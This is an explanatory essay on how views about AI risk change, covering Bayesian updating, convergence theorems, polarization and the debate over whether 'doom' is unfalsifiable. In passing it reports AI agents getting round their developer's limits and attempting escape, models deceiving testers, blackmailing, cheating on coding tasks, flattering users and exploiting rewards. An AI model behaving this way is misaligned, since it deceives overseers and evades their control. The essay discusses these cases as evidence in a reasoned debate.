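# Do views about AI risk change by Bayesian updating or by a leap?

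## What is the difference between updating and a leap?

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. Informed people disagree widely about how high that chance is. We can call those who think it is high concerned and those who think it is low skeptical. Some people move from one camp towards the other. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), the programmer and blogger Fernando Borretti recounts going from optimism about AI to extreme concern, partly through a slow build-up of tiny pieces of evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). Others become less concerned, and the forum post *my ai vibes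 are shifting* records a drop from about 5% to about 1%, which its writer admits is more a feeling than a calculation.

A worldview here means a connected set of assumptions, standards of evidence and habits of attention through which a person reads new facts. On the updating account, people change their worldview by accumulating evidence and learning from it in a way that probability theory describes exactly. People with different starting points should therefore come closer together as the evidence they share outweighs their differences. On the leap account, some changes alter how a person frames the question, what she notices or what she counts as good evidence, and the theory of updating cannot capture that.

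### Conditioning and Bayes's theorem

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how credences ought to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the two norms it rests on. First, a person's credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities should add up to 1. Second, when she learns something, she should set her credence to zero in every possibility it rules out, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

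The second norm is conditioning, which says that a person's new credence in a hypothesis should equal the credence she earlier gave it on the supposition that this evidence would turn up. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates the norm with the idea that learning should reflect one's past suppositions. Under conditioning, if a person thinks one possibility twice as likely as another, and the evidence fits both equally well, she must still think it twice as likely afterwards.

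The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 1% is 1:99 and 50% is 1:1. Bayes's theorem, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a bar for "given":

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

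The prior is the credence a person holds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the credence she holds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains that a ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates updating with mortality figures. About 0.87% of the Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died within the year, so that is the prior probability that an American picked at random died. Some 57% of those who died were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio for being 75 or older is about ten. Learning that the person was that old raises the probability of death to 8.2%, which is still low because the prior was so low.

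Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe (extinction or permanent disempowerment). She learns of five findings, one after another, and judges each to be three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

| Findings so far | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3:99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9:99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27:99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81:99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243:99 | 71% |

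Every finding triples the odds, but the first raises the probability by two percentage points and the fifth raises it by twenty-six. A friend who saw only the percentages would probably date her change of mind to the last two findings, and she might too, although they were no stronger as evidence than the first two.

She may multiply the ratios only if the findings are independent of each other, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* breaks the likelihood ratio for a body of evidence into a product under this condition. If her five findings are five newspaper reports of one experiment, she has one finding and should stop near 3%. Some disputes over whether the evidence about AI "adds up" are arguably disputes over how many separate pieces of evidence there are.

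The rule also works downwards. Five findings, each with a ratio of one third, would bring a person from 71% back to 1%. The forum writer's drop from 5% to 1% matches evidence with a combined ratio of about one fifth.

A single finding with a ratio of 243 would also take her from 1% to 71%. Something like this happened to physicists in 1919, when Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions observed that the Sun bends passing light as Einstein's theory of general relativity predicted. A physicist who had put most of her credence in possibilities where light does not bend that way had to set that credence to zero and scale up the rest. Her credence in Einstein's theory would rise steeply, unless it had been exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Hinton's switch may be similar. He attributed it to AI's progress over the previous five years, and he cut his estimate of the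 time until machines surpass people from as much as 50 years to between 5 and 20.

Strict conditioning requires a person to become certain of the evidence, which seldom happens. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a looser rule. If an experience changes a person's credence in E to some value q short of 1, their new credence in H should be q times their old credence in H given E, plus (1 − q) times their old credence in H given not-E. In Jeffrey's example, a gambler sees a cloudy sky, thinks a muddy racecourse more likely than before, and so becomes more confident in a horse that runs well in mud, all without becoming certain of anything. The updating account can easily adopt Jeffrey's rule because the gambler's estimates of the horse's chances on mud and on dry ground have not changed.

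### Three things that "leap" can mean

An abrupt change of mind, which some people call a leap, can still be Bayesian updating. As the arithmetic above shows, conditioning on one strong piece of evidence can change a probability sharply in a single step.

Others mean that the change was irrational, i.e. that it didn't fit what the person learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of George, who thinks the New York Yankees are more likely than the Boston Red Sox to win a baseball championship, learns only that the Yankees beat the Red Sox last night, and reverses his opinion. An irrational change can also be slow. A reader who counts the same experiment again each time a newspaper mentions it will gradually raise their estimate of the risk over months without justification.

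In the disputed sense, a leap is a change in belief that conditioning cannot represent. Einstein's work in 1915 may be an example. He worked out that his new theory entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. But he had observed nothing new, and conditioning on nothing new leaves every credence unchanged. Defenders of conditioning reply that he learned a logical fact, that the theory entails the old data, and conditioned on that. Critics answer that this is hard to reconcile with the framework's first norm, which seems to require a person to know all such logical facts already. Neither side thinks Einstein was unreasonable, and the dispute doesn't depend on how long the calculation took him.

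### The two accounts at their strongest

*Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), by the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, is probably the best defence of the updating account. Salmon granted that scientists who share the same evidence prefer different theories, and that their preferences draw on judgment nobody can fully spell out. He proposed that they may all be running the same Bayesian calculation on different inputs. A trained person's sense of whether a hypothesis is simple, or resembles ones that have worked before, enters the calculation as a prior. This prior is a rough estimate, based on long experience, of how often hypotheses of that kind succeed.

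A Bayesian should switch to the rival hypothesis exactly when the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds the prior odds against it. Someone who initially finds a benign future ten times as plausible as a catastrophic one should switch once the evidence favours catastrophe by more than ten to one. The switch may feel like a conversion, but it results from the same multiplication as any other update.

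Salmon also answers the complaint that people can always explain away evidence that does not suit them. When a theory makes an observation improbable, its defenders can add an assumption, which he calls a plausible scenario, that makes the observation expected. A skeptic who hears that a model deceived its testers may add that the test invited deception, and a concerned person who is reminded of years of harmless use may add that the models were too weak to do harm. Both moves are legitimate, but in each case the theory with the added assumption has a lower prior than the theory alone. Salmon concedes, however, that evidence swamps differences in priors only where people agree about the likelihoods.

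Before a person can update on evidence, she needs a description of the question, a set of facts and possibilities in mind, and a view of how much each kind of evidence should count. Defenders of the strongest version of the leap account hold that these are exactly the things that change when a worldview changes, and they do not claim that anyone who makes the leap has abandoned reason.

Framing is the way a person describes and organises a question or a body of facts. Borretti slowly accumulated evidence, but his framing also changed. He used to reason from the history of automation, which has eliminated nearly all the jobs of 1790 and left people richer and healthier. Later he began to ask what leverage people would have over a state that no longer needed their work. He had learned nothing new about the history of automation, but he now saw its future as a question about power rather than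 jobs. This shift can be compared to seeing the duck-rabbit drawing first as one animal and then as the other.

Salience is how readily something comes to mind and how much attention it gets. Joe Carlsmith, who was working on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that he had long taken the arguments seriously while the danger felt abstract. New language models then jolted him, even though he had expected, in theory, that they would improve fast.

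A person's standards of evidence are her rules for how much weight each kind of evidence or argument deserves. She might come to think that a careful argument about machines nobody has built yet can justify real worry, or that only measured results can. Either change revises, all at once, the likelihood ratio she assigns to everything she has read on the subject. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn saw something similar in scientists' conversions from one theory to another.

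All three rely on the fact that conditioning preserves the ratio of credences between any two possibilities that fit the evidence equally well. If a new frame or standard changes that ratio while the known facts stay the same, conditioning on those facts cannot have produced the change. The natural reply in defence of updating is that the person did learn something, such as an argument or the fact that she had been neglecting a possibility. The crux between the accounts is whether such a reply is always available and, if it is, whether it still explains anything. This question favours neither camp on AI, since a concerned person can come to see stories of catastrophe as mere storytelling, just as a skeptic can stop seeing them that way.

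### How people change their minds, how they should, and what a model can represent

Much of the argument over updating is confused because people mix up three questions. The descriptive question is how people change their minds, and the normative question is how they should. The representational question is whether a probability model can reproduce the change, regardless of its cause or whether it was wise.

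*Changing Minds*, a 2026 blog post, says that most scientists and programmers assume people are roughly Bayesian, and that this is mostly true where nobody has an emotional stake. The assumption fails for beliefs that mark membership of a group, because giving up the belief can mean leaving the group. People then search much harder for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, and since the flaws they find are often real, they believe they are being rigorous. The post also cites the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct, but acknowledges that some studies have failed to replicate it cleanly. Views about AI risk may well mark group membership for some concerned people and some skeptics.

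Such findings count against conditioning as a description of how people change their beliefs, but not as a norm for how they should. The best-known defence of the Bayesian norms, the Dutch book argument, does not depend on how people actually reason. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true. She loses money because her credences add up to more than 1. Philosophers have extended the argument to credences that change in some way other than by conditioning.

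Even if a change of mind can be represented as Bayesian updating, the person may not have made any such calculation, and the change may not have been reasonable. A modeller may find some prior, however strange, from which a biased person's change of mind follows by conditioning. As Salmon remarks, it is rather easy to construct perverse systems of belief that are perfectly coherent.

### One incident, two readings

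Whether people update or leap matters in practice to someone who has to present an argument. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), an employee of an AI safety organisation recalls knowing the arguments for years and putting the chance of doom at 5 to 15%, without quite believing in it. Then news came that AI agents had got round the limits their developer had set. The writer now regards serious loss of control as the default path unless society responds, attributes this change to "the vividness of this incident", and describes finally removing a prior that had served as an emotional buffer.

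Much of this looks like ordinary updating. The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI under evaluation would try to escape, and had expected better of the company involved, so the news was surprising and therefore strong evidence. But Bayesian updating multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so the prior still affects the result, and the vividness of the evidence is not part of the calculation.

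If the incident changed the writer's view by serving as evidence, a presenter should give the next audience the facts that determine the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable such behaviour was if AI systems are on course to escape human control with how probable it was if they are not. The behaviour could be probable even in the second case, for example because the developer had removed the usual safeguards and pressed the agents to succeed. A skeptic can argue that the two probabilities are close. If the incident instead changed what the writer paid attention to, the same facts may not move a listener who sees them as a computer security problem. The presenter, whether concerned or skeptical, would then have to argue about how to describe the incident before anyone could agree on what it is evidence for.

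## When does shared evidence bring people with different priors together?

Since the 1950s, statisticians and logicians have proved several versions of the updating account's claim that shared evidence brings people's views together. Bayesians rely on these proofs to answer the complaint that priors are merely subjective. The proofs are sound, but their conditions are demanding, and even two people who meet them may disagree for a long time and move further apart before their views converge.

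### What the theorems assume and what they prove

Leonard Savage proved an early version of this result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He imagined people choosing among finitely many hypotheses while they watch repeated, independent observations, such as coin flips. They agree on how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis, and each gives the true hypothesis a credence above zero. As the observations accumulate, each person's credence in the true hypothesis almost certainly approaches 1, so their credences converge.

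Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 60% of the time, and it is in fact biased. A head is 1.2 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair, and a tail is 0.8 times as probable. Ten flips of the biased coin typically give six heads and four tails, which multiply the odds on bias by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. A hundred typical flips multiply the odds by about 7.5, and a thousand by about 550 million. The prior odds enter the calculation only once, so the evidence eventually outweighs any prior except zero. A short run of flips can favor the fair coin by chance, but this becomes less probable as the run gets longer.

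David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. They did not assume that the observations are independent or that people agree about likelihoods. Each person simply has a probability for everything that an endless stream of observations might bring. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state the theorem for two people with probabilities P and Q. The distance between the two people is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

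d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 when they agree about everything, and 1 when one of them is sure of some event that the other rules out. The theorem's main condition is absolute continuity, which means that P(A) = 0 whenever Q(A) = 0. If P is the first person's credences and Q the second's, this means the second gives some probability to everything the first thinks possible. Suppose this holds, and both see the same growing body of evidence, which would eventually settle every question they have credences about. Then the first person must give probability 1 to the distance shrinking to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, so must the second.

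QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof, which tracks the ratio of the probabilities the two people gave in advance to the observations so far. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite value above zero. As it converges, new observations change it less and less, so the two people must be giving each new observation nearly the same probability.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended the idea in 1982 to hypotheses stated as sentences in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic. They assumed that any two possible worlds differ in some observation, so that the observations together determine whether each sentence is true. A person's credence in each sentence then goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, again with probability 1. If two people assign probability zero to exactly the same sentences, their credences converge.

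For two people with different priors to converge, neither can assign zero probability to a hypothesis the other thinks possible, both must see the same evidence, and that evidence must distinguish the hypotheses. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers a different situation, in which people share a prior but have private information.

None of these theorems guarantees agreement after a fixed amount of evidence, because some priors are far enough apart that the people who hold them will still disagree after seeing it. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, one of whom starts by giving heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After 600 flips, they are only about one percentage point apart on the next flip. But their largest disagreement about any claim concerning the coin's future flips has fallen only from 99 percentage points to 23. Halving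 that gap takes roughly four times as many flips.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because "probability 1" means the person's own probability. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour's remark that a related theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it.

Nielsen and Stewart also work out what happens when the condition about zeros partly fails. Suppose Ben thinks the coin's long-run share of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and spreads his credence so evenly that no exact value gets a positive probability. Ann gives 30% to the coin being exactly fair and otherwise agrees with Ben. By their theorem, Ann must give a 70% probability to the two merging and a 30% probability to their ending up at the maximum distance of 1. If the coin is exactly fair, Ann becomes increasingly sure that it is, while Ben's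 credence that it is fair stays at zero, even though they make almost identical predictions about the next flip. Ben need not be dogmatic, since nobody can give a positive probability to every number on a continuous scale.

### Why the gap can grow before it closes

Two people who agree about likelihoods multiply their odds by the same number every time they learn something. If C stands for the concerned person's prior odds and S for the skeptical person's, then after evidence with likelihood ratio L:

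(C × L) / (S × L) = C / S

The L cancels for every piece of evidence they share, so the ratio between their odds never changes.

In one forecasting study, skeptical participants typically gave an AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance, while concerned participants typically gave it 20%. As odds, these are about 1:832 and 1:4, which differ by a factor of 208. The table shows how two people who start at these odds update when they agree completely about how strong the evidence is.

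| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Skeptical person | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

The concerned person's odds are 208 times the skeptical person's in every row. Their percentages eventually converge only because neither can exceed 100%. The gap between them first more than quadruples, and it returns to its original size only when the likelihood ratio reaches about 3,300. If the evidence comes as independent findings that each triple the odds, the gap is widest after the fourth finding and becomes smaller than it was at the start only after the eighth.

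The skeptical person has changed her odds by exactly the same factor as the concerned person. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 has raised her credence about ninetyfold, but she still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who saw only the second and third rows might mistakenly conclude that she was refusing to listen.

By contrast, evidence of safety with a ratio of 1/100 takes this pair to 0.001% and 0.25%, which closes nearly all of the gap at once, because both start below 50%. For two people who start at 80% and 99.88%, evidence of danger closes the gap immediately and evidence of safety first widens it.

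### Moving apart on the same evidence

If two people disagree about likelihoods, the same finding can push them in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart show that these opposite shifts move them further apart exactly when the finding's likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the person with the higher credence.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) explain in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* how two people can see the same evidence and move further apart without either making a mistake. Two doctors lean towards different diagnoses for the same patient. A test shows high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in her own diagnosis. Both could be right to do so if the meaning of the result depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose high cholesterol is most probable when a patient has the first disease and low blood sugar, or the second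 disease and high blood sugar. Even if the doctors agree completely about how both diseases work, one who expects low blood sugar should then take the result as evidence for the first disease, and one who expects high blood sugar should take it as evidence for the second.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a company reports that it caught a model deceiving its testers and trained the behaviour away. Two people agree that what the report implies depends on whether such training removes the cause of the deception or only hides it. If it removes the cause, they think such a report has a 60% probability in a world heading for safety and a 30% probability in one heading for catastrophe. If it only hides the deception, they swap the two figures.

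The skeptical person is 90% sure that the training removes the cause. Averaging over both possibilities, she gives the report a probability of 33% if catastrophe is coming and 57% if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is about 0.58, so her credence in catastrophe falls from 0.12% to 0.07%. The concerned person is 90% sure that the training only hides the symptom, so her ratio is about 1.7 and her credence rises from 20% to 30%. Both have conditioned correctly on the same report, and both started from the same four conditional probabilities for it.

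Shared evidence can even move people from agreement to disagreement. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart borrow, one person gives a claim a credence of 10% and another gives it 90%. They are about to toss a fair coin. Both give 50% to the proposition that the coin and the claim "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or it lands tails and the claim is false. They see it land heads. The proposition is now true if and only if the claim is, so the first person's credence in the proposition drops to 10% and the second's rises to 90%.

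This defence of polarization has limits. Jern and colleagues prove that two people cannot move in opposite directions if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and they agree on how. For them to do so, some other factor, like the blood sugar, must also affect the evidence, and they must disagree about that factor. The structures that allow people to move apart also allow them to move towards each other from opposite sides, so it would be inconsistent to call such convergence rational in principle and divergence irrational.

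Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies with conflicting results about whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Psychologists have usually attributed this to biased reasoning. But a participant might have assumed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagree with her. She could then reasonably discount the study that went against her view and give more weight to the one that supported it. The participants could therefore have been reasoning well, although this doesn't show that they were. In an experiment that Jern and colleagues ran themselves, people tended to change their beliefs in directions consistent with probability theory.

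Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, accepts that Bayesians can diverge on shared evidence but argues that these models cannot explain why real polarization is predictable. People sort themselves into ideological groups, and their beliefs then often shift in directions that anyone could have predicted. A standard Bayesian cannot expect her own credence to move in a particular direction, because she would already have moved it. If someone joins a community of AI pessimists or optimists knowing that she will probably come to share its views, ordinary conditioning does not fully explain the change in her beliefs.

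### Does the evidence about AI risk meet the conditions?

The condition about zeros looks easy to meet here. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% has not ruled it out, and enough evidence would raise her estimate to 92%. The condition is harder to meet for possibilities that a person has never considered, because she has given them no credence.

The condition that the evidence must distinguish the hypotheses is much harder to satisfy. People can flip a coin a thousand times, but extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to update on it. Permanent disempowerment might leave survivors who could agree about what had happened, but by then their agreement would be of no use. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under one theory and no chance under its rival. Ten uneventful years have a probability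 of 82% under the first theory and 100% under the second, so they lower a credence of 20% in the first theory only to 17%. If a theory predicts no danger until AI reaches some future level of capability, uneventful years before then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change anyone's credence in it.

The evidence therefore has to come indirectly, from how today's systems behave, how well training controls them and how past technologies developed. Each of these bears on catastrophe only through a further assumption, such as that weak systems are a good guide to strong ones. These assumptions play the same part as the blood sugar in the doctors' case. More evidence could in principle settle them too, since Blackwell and Dubins did not require people to agree about likelihoods at the start. But their theorem does require evidence that eventually settles every question, and people deciding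 what to do about AI may not have it in time.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, and that these AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this theory makes no predictions that anyone could test beforehand. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and acknowledge that critics say their own work endangers the world. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, not for Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence. They find that the book's main chapter on why AIs would turn out badly contains a dialogue between aliens and a story about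 an invented company, but almost no experiments. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, yet have treated each development as compatible with their theory.

In Bayesian terms, a theory is unfalsifiable in this sense if every observation we could make in time is as probable on the theory as on its rivals. All the likelihood ratios are then 1, and everyone keeps their prior. So even a correct charge of unfalsifiability is no evidence that the theory is false. Vojta Kovarik's *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect* gives an example of a true claim that people could be unable to test. In the distant future, when other galaxies have receded out of sight, astronomers could not confirm that the universe looks much the same everywhere, and what they could see would suggest that it does not.

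The charge is stronger against very high confidence. Someone who began at 1% and is now at 99% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 9,800, and she cannot have got that from observations her opponents also expected. Her confidence must have come from an argument or been in her prior all along. The same goes for skeptics, because falling from 50% to 0.12% takes a combined ratio of about 1 to 832.

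In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. They think we should expect such behaviour if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are typical of humans, and that most chatbots rarely do such things. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that some of the behaviour is hardly human, such as one model's obsession with spirals, and that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, given that ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis. I think S.K.'s second point is more important, because whether a drive is alien or human affects the odds of catastrophe only to the extent that powerful AIs with human drives would be safer.

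A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Barnett and colleagues raised a different problem with this evidence. Researchers knew that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards long before anyone applied the idea to superintelligence. In a 1998 simulation, for instance, the designers rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, and it learned to ride in circles. If skeptics also expected language models to exploit rewards this way, then seeing it happen does little to support doom over rival hypotheses.

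People also disagree about what friendly behaviour by AIs shows. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training, and that we rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever their underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. This comparison is of limited help, because we give the poisoning theory a tiny prior only after long experience of coworkers, very few of whom are poisoners, and we have no comparable experience of powerful AIs. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so even a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. On that view,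 we should expect good behaviour whether or not a model's goals are hostile, so good behaviour is weak evidence about those goals.

Barnett and colleagues make two claims that are in some tension. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict plotting that we do not see. If it does predict plotting, we have tested it and it has done badly. Salmon's point that an added assumption lowers a theory's prior is probably the best way to reconcile the two claims. Suppose that, before language models existed, a believer in doom gave equal credence to two versions of the theory, one in which weak AIs already misbehave badly and one in which they behave well until they are strong. Suppose too that rival theories made good behaviour almost certain. Good behaviour then rules out the first version, so the likelihood ratio is about one half, and a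 credence of 20% should fall to 11%. A believer who had always expected weak AIs to behave well would have no reason to make this reduction. The size of the update therefore depends on what people actually predicted, which is why the two sides argue so much about Yudkowsky's record.

Others who replied questioned whether observation is the right test. One forum participant argued that many of the dangerous behaviours would appear only in very capable systems, so the case for expecting them has to be partly logical. If a person can think of a way to deceive her trainers, a sufficiently capable AI could do so too. The same participant complained that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial, although the aim was only to show that the behaviour is possible. Kovarik does not count nuclear winter as untestable, even though nobody has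 observed one, because we can demonstrate it in simplified models that many people accept as roughly accurate. Experiments on today's AIs could play a similar role for AI risk if both sides agreed beforehand which ones were informative.

People with different priors about AI risk do not yet agree even on which analogies apply. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them with other desires, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can act only on the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly, and so resembles a person's upbringing more than the evolution of a species. A forum participant answered that developers adjust all those connections with a simple, general rule that would fit easily into a genome, so their control is much less precise than it sounds. If training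 is like evolution, the mismatch between evolution's "goal" and ours is evidence that AIs will also end up with goals their training didn't aim for, but if it is more like upbringing, the fact that children mostly absorb the values around them is evidence against this.

The two sides also disagree about how much more evidence there will be. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not to defeat humanity, much as Microsoft is today. Developers could find and fix problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and everyone could see how well the fixes worked. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AIs too weak to provide a real test and AIs too strong for humanity to survive. If Barnett and colleagues are right, concerned and skeptical people will share a lot of informative evidence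 while there is still time to act on it, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the evidence that would bring the two camps together will come only when the catastrophe happens.

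## Is it a mistake to grow more worried when AI does what one had predicted?

Each time a company releases a much better AI system, some people who had not worried about AI risk begin to worry. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that many of them are making a mistake, one he has made himself. If they already expected AI to improve this much, they should have been about as worried before the release as after it. But if the system surprised them, or if they also learned that experts were alarmed, they had new evidence.

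### What a Bayesian can predict about her own credence

Carlsmith shows that a Bayesian can sometimes predict which way her credence will move. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise to 100%. But she should not raise it in advance, because the 1% chance that it will fall 99 points, to zero, offsets the 99% chance that it will rise one point.

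They must always cancel out. Suppose a person is about to learn whether E is true. If she conditions, she will end up with credence P(H | E) or P(H | not-E), and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) = P(H)

The left side adds the probability that H and E are both true to the probability that H is true and E is false, so the total is her present credence in H. The same holds for any number of possible findings, and for any number of findings in a row.

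Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which had not been released when he wrote. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her overall credence in catastrophe should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She can be 80% confident that she will become more worried, but only by 8 percentage points. If GPT-6 isn't scary smart, her credence will fall by 32 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are equal, since 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32.

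There is also a limit on how much a predicted event can raise a credence. P(H | E) is the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E, and H and E together cannot be more probable than H alone. So

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Under Bayesian updating, someone who was almost certain that AI would do something can grow only slightly more worried when it does. If she gave the event a 99% chance, seeing it happen can multiply her credence in an AI catastrophe by at most about 1.01. The limit is 1.25 for an event she gave an 80% chance, and 25 for one she gave a 4% chance.

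Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The group also predicted how AI would score on several benchmarks related to AI research, and their median forecasts were mostly accurate. A forecaster who had been confident of those scores, and then cited them as the reason for a much higher credence in extinction, would be making the mistake Carlsmith has in mind.

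### How much more worried can someone expect to become?

Carlsmith's best-known rule is that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that her credence will rise x-fold. To see why, let p be her present credence and q the chance that it will reach x × p. Since credences cannot be negative, her average future credence is at least q × x × p. That average must equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. The rule covers even a brief rise to x × p, because once her credence gets there, she should expect it to stay there on average.

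A person at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. The rule is strictest for people with very low credences. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad later called this too generous, and doubts that such estimates make good sense.) Someone at that figure can give at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If GPT-6 is impressive enough to take her to 1%, she must have given at most a one in 50,000 chance to its being that impressive. If she had thought it more likely than not, it could at most have doubled her credence, to 0.00004%.

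The rule also applies to people who are waiting for a particular signal. Suppose a skeptic intends to keep her credence in doom below one in a thousand until a journal such as *Nature* publishes the argument for it. She thinks there is a 10% chance of this happening, and that it would raise her credence above 1%. Since 10% of 1% is one in a thousand, her credence should already be higher than that. The same limits apply to concerned people. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, so she can think it at most 1% likely that her credence in survival will ever reach 1%.

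Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a chance of catastrophe of about 8% if such AI is developed. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant when faced with machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. The doubling alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since a Bayesian may give such a rise a chance of up to 50%. The mismatch between his 8% and the reaction he already expected is better evidence.

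### When worry should rise on schedule

A person should usually expect new evidence to favour whatever she now thinks is true. Carlsmith imagines a scientist who doesn't believe in God but gives a tiny probability to God appearing before her in a tower of flames. Each moment this doesn't happen should slightly lower her credence in God, so she should expect to die with even less faith than she has now. Similarly, a skeptic about AI risk should usually expect to grow calmer, for example because researchers learn how models work inside or tests turn up no signs of deception. If she expects to grow more worried, her current estimate of the risk may be too low.

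There are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is none, she will pass a sign to that effect one mile down. She thinks 10% of waterfalls are big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and her credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and it will fall to zero. She is right to expect to become more worried, even though she expects to survive.

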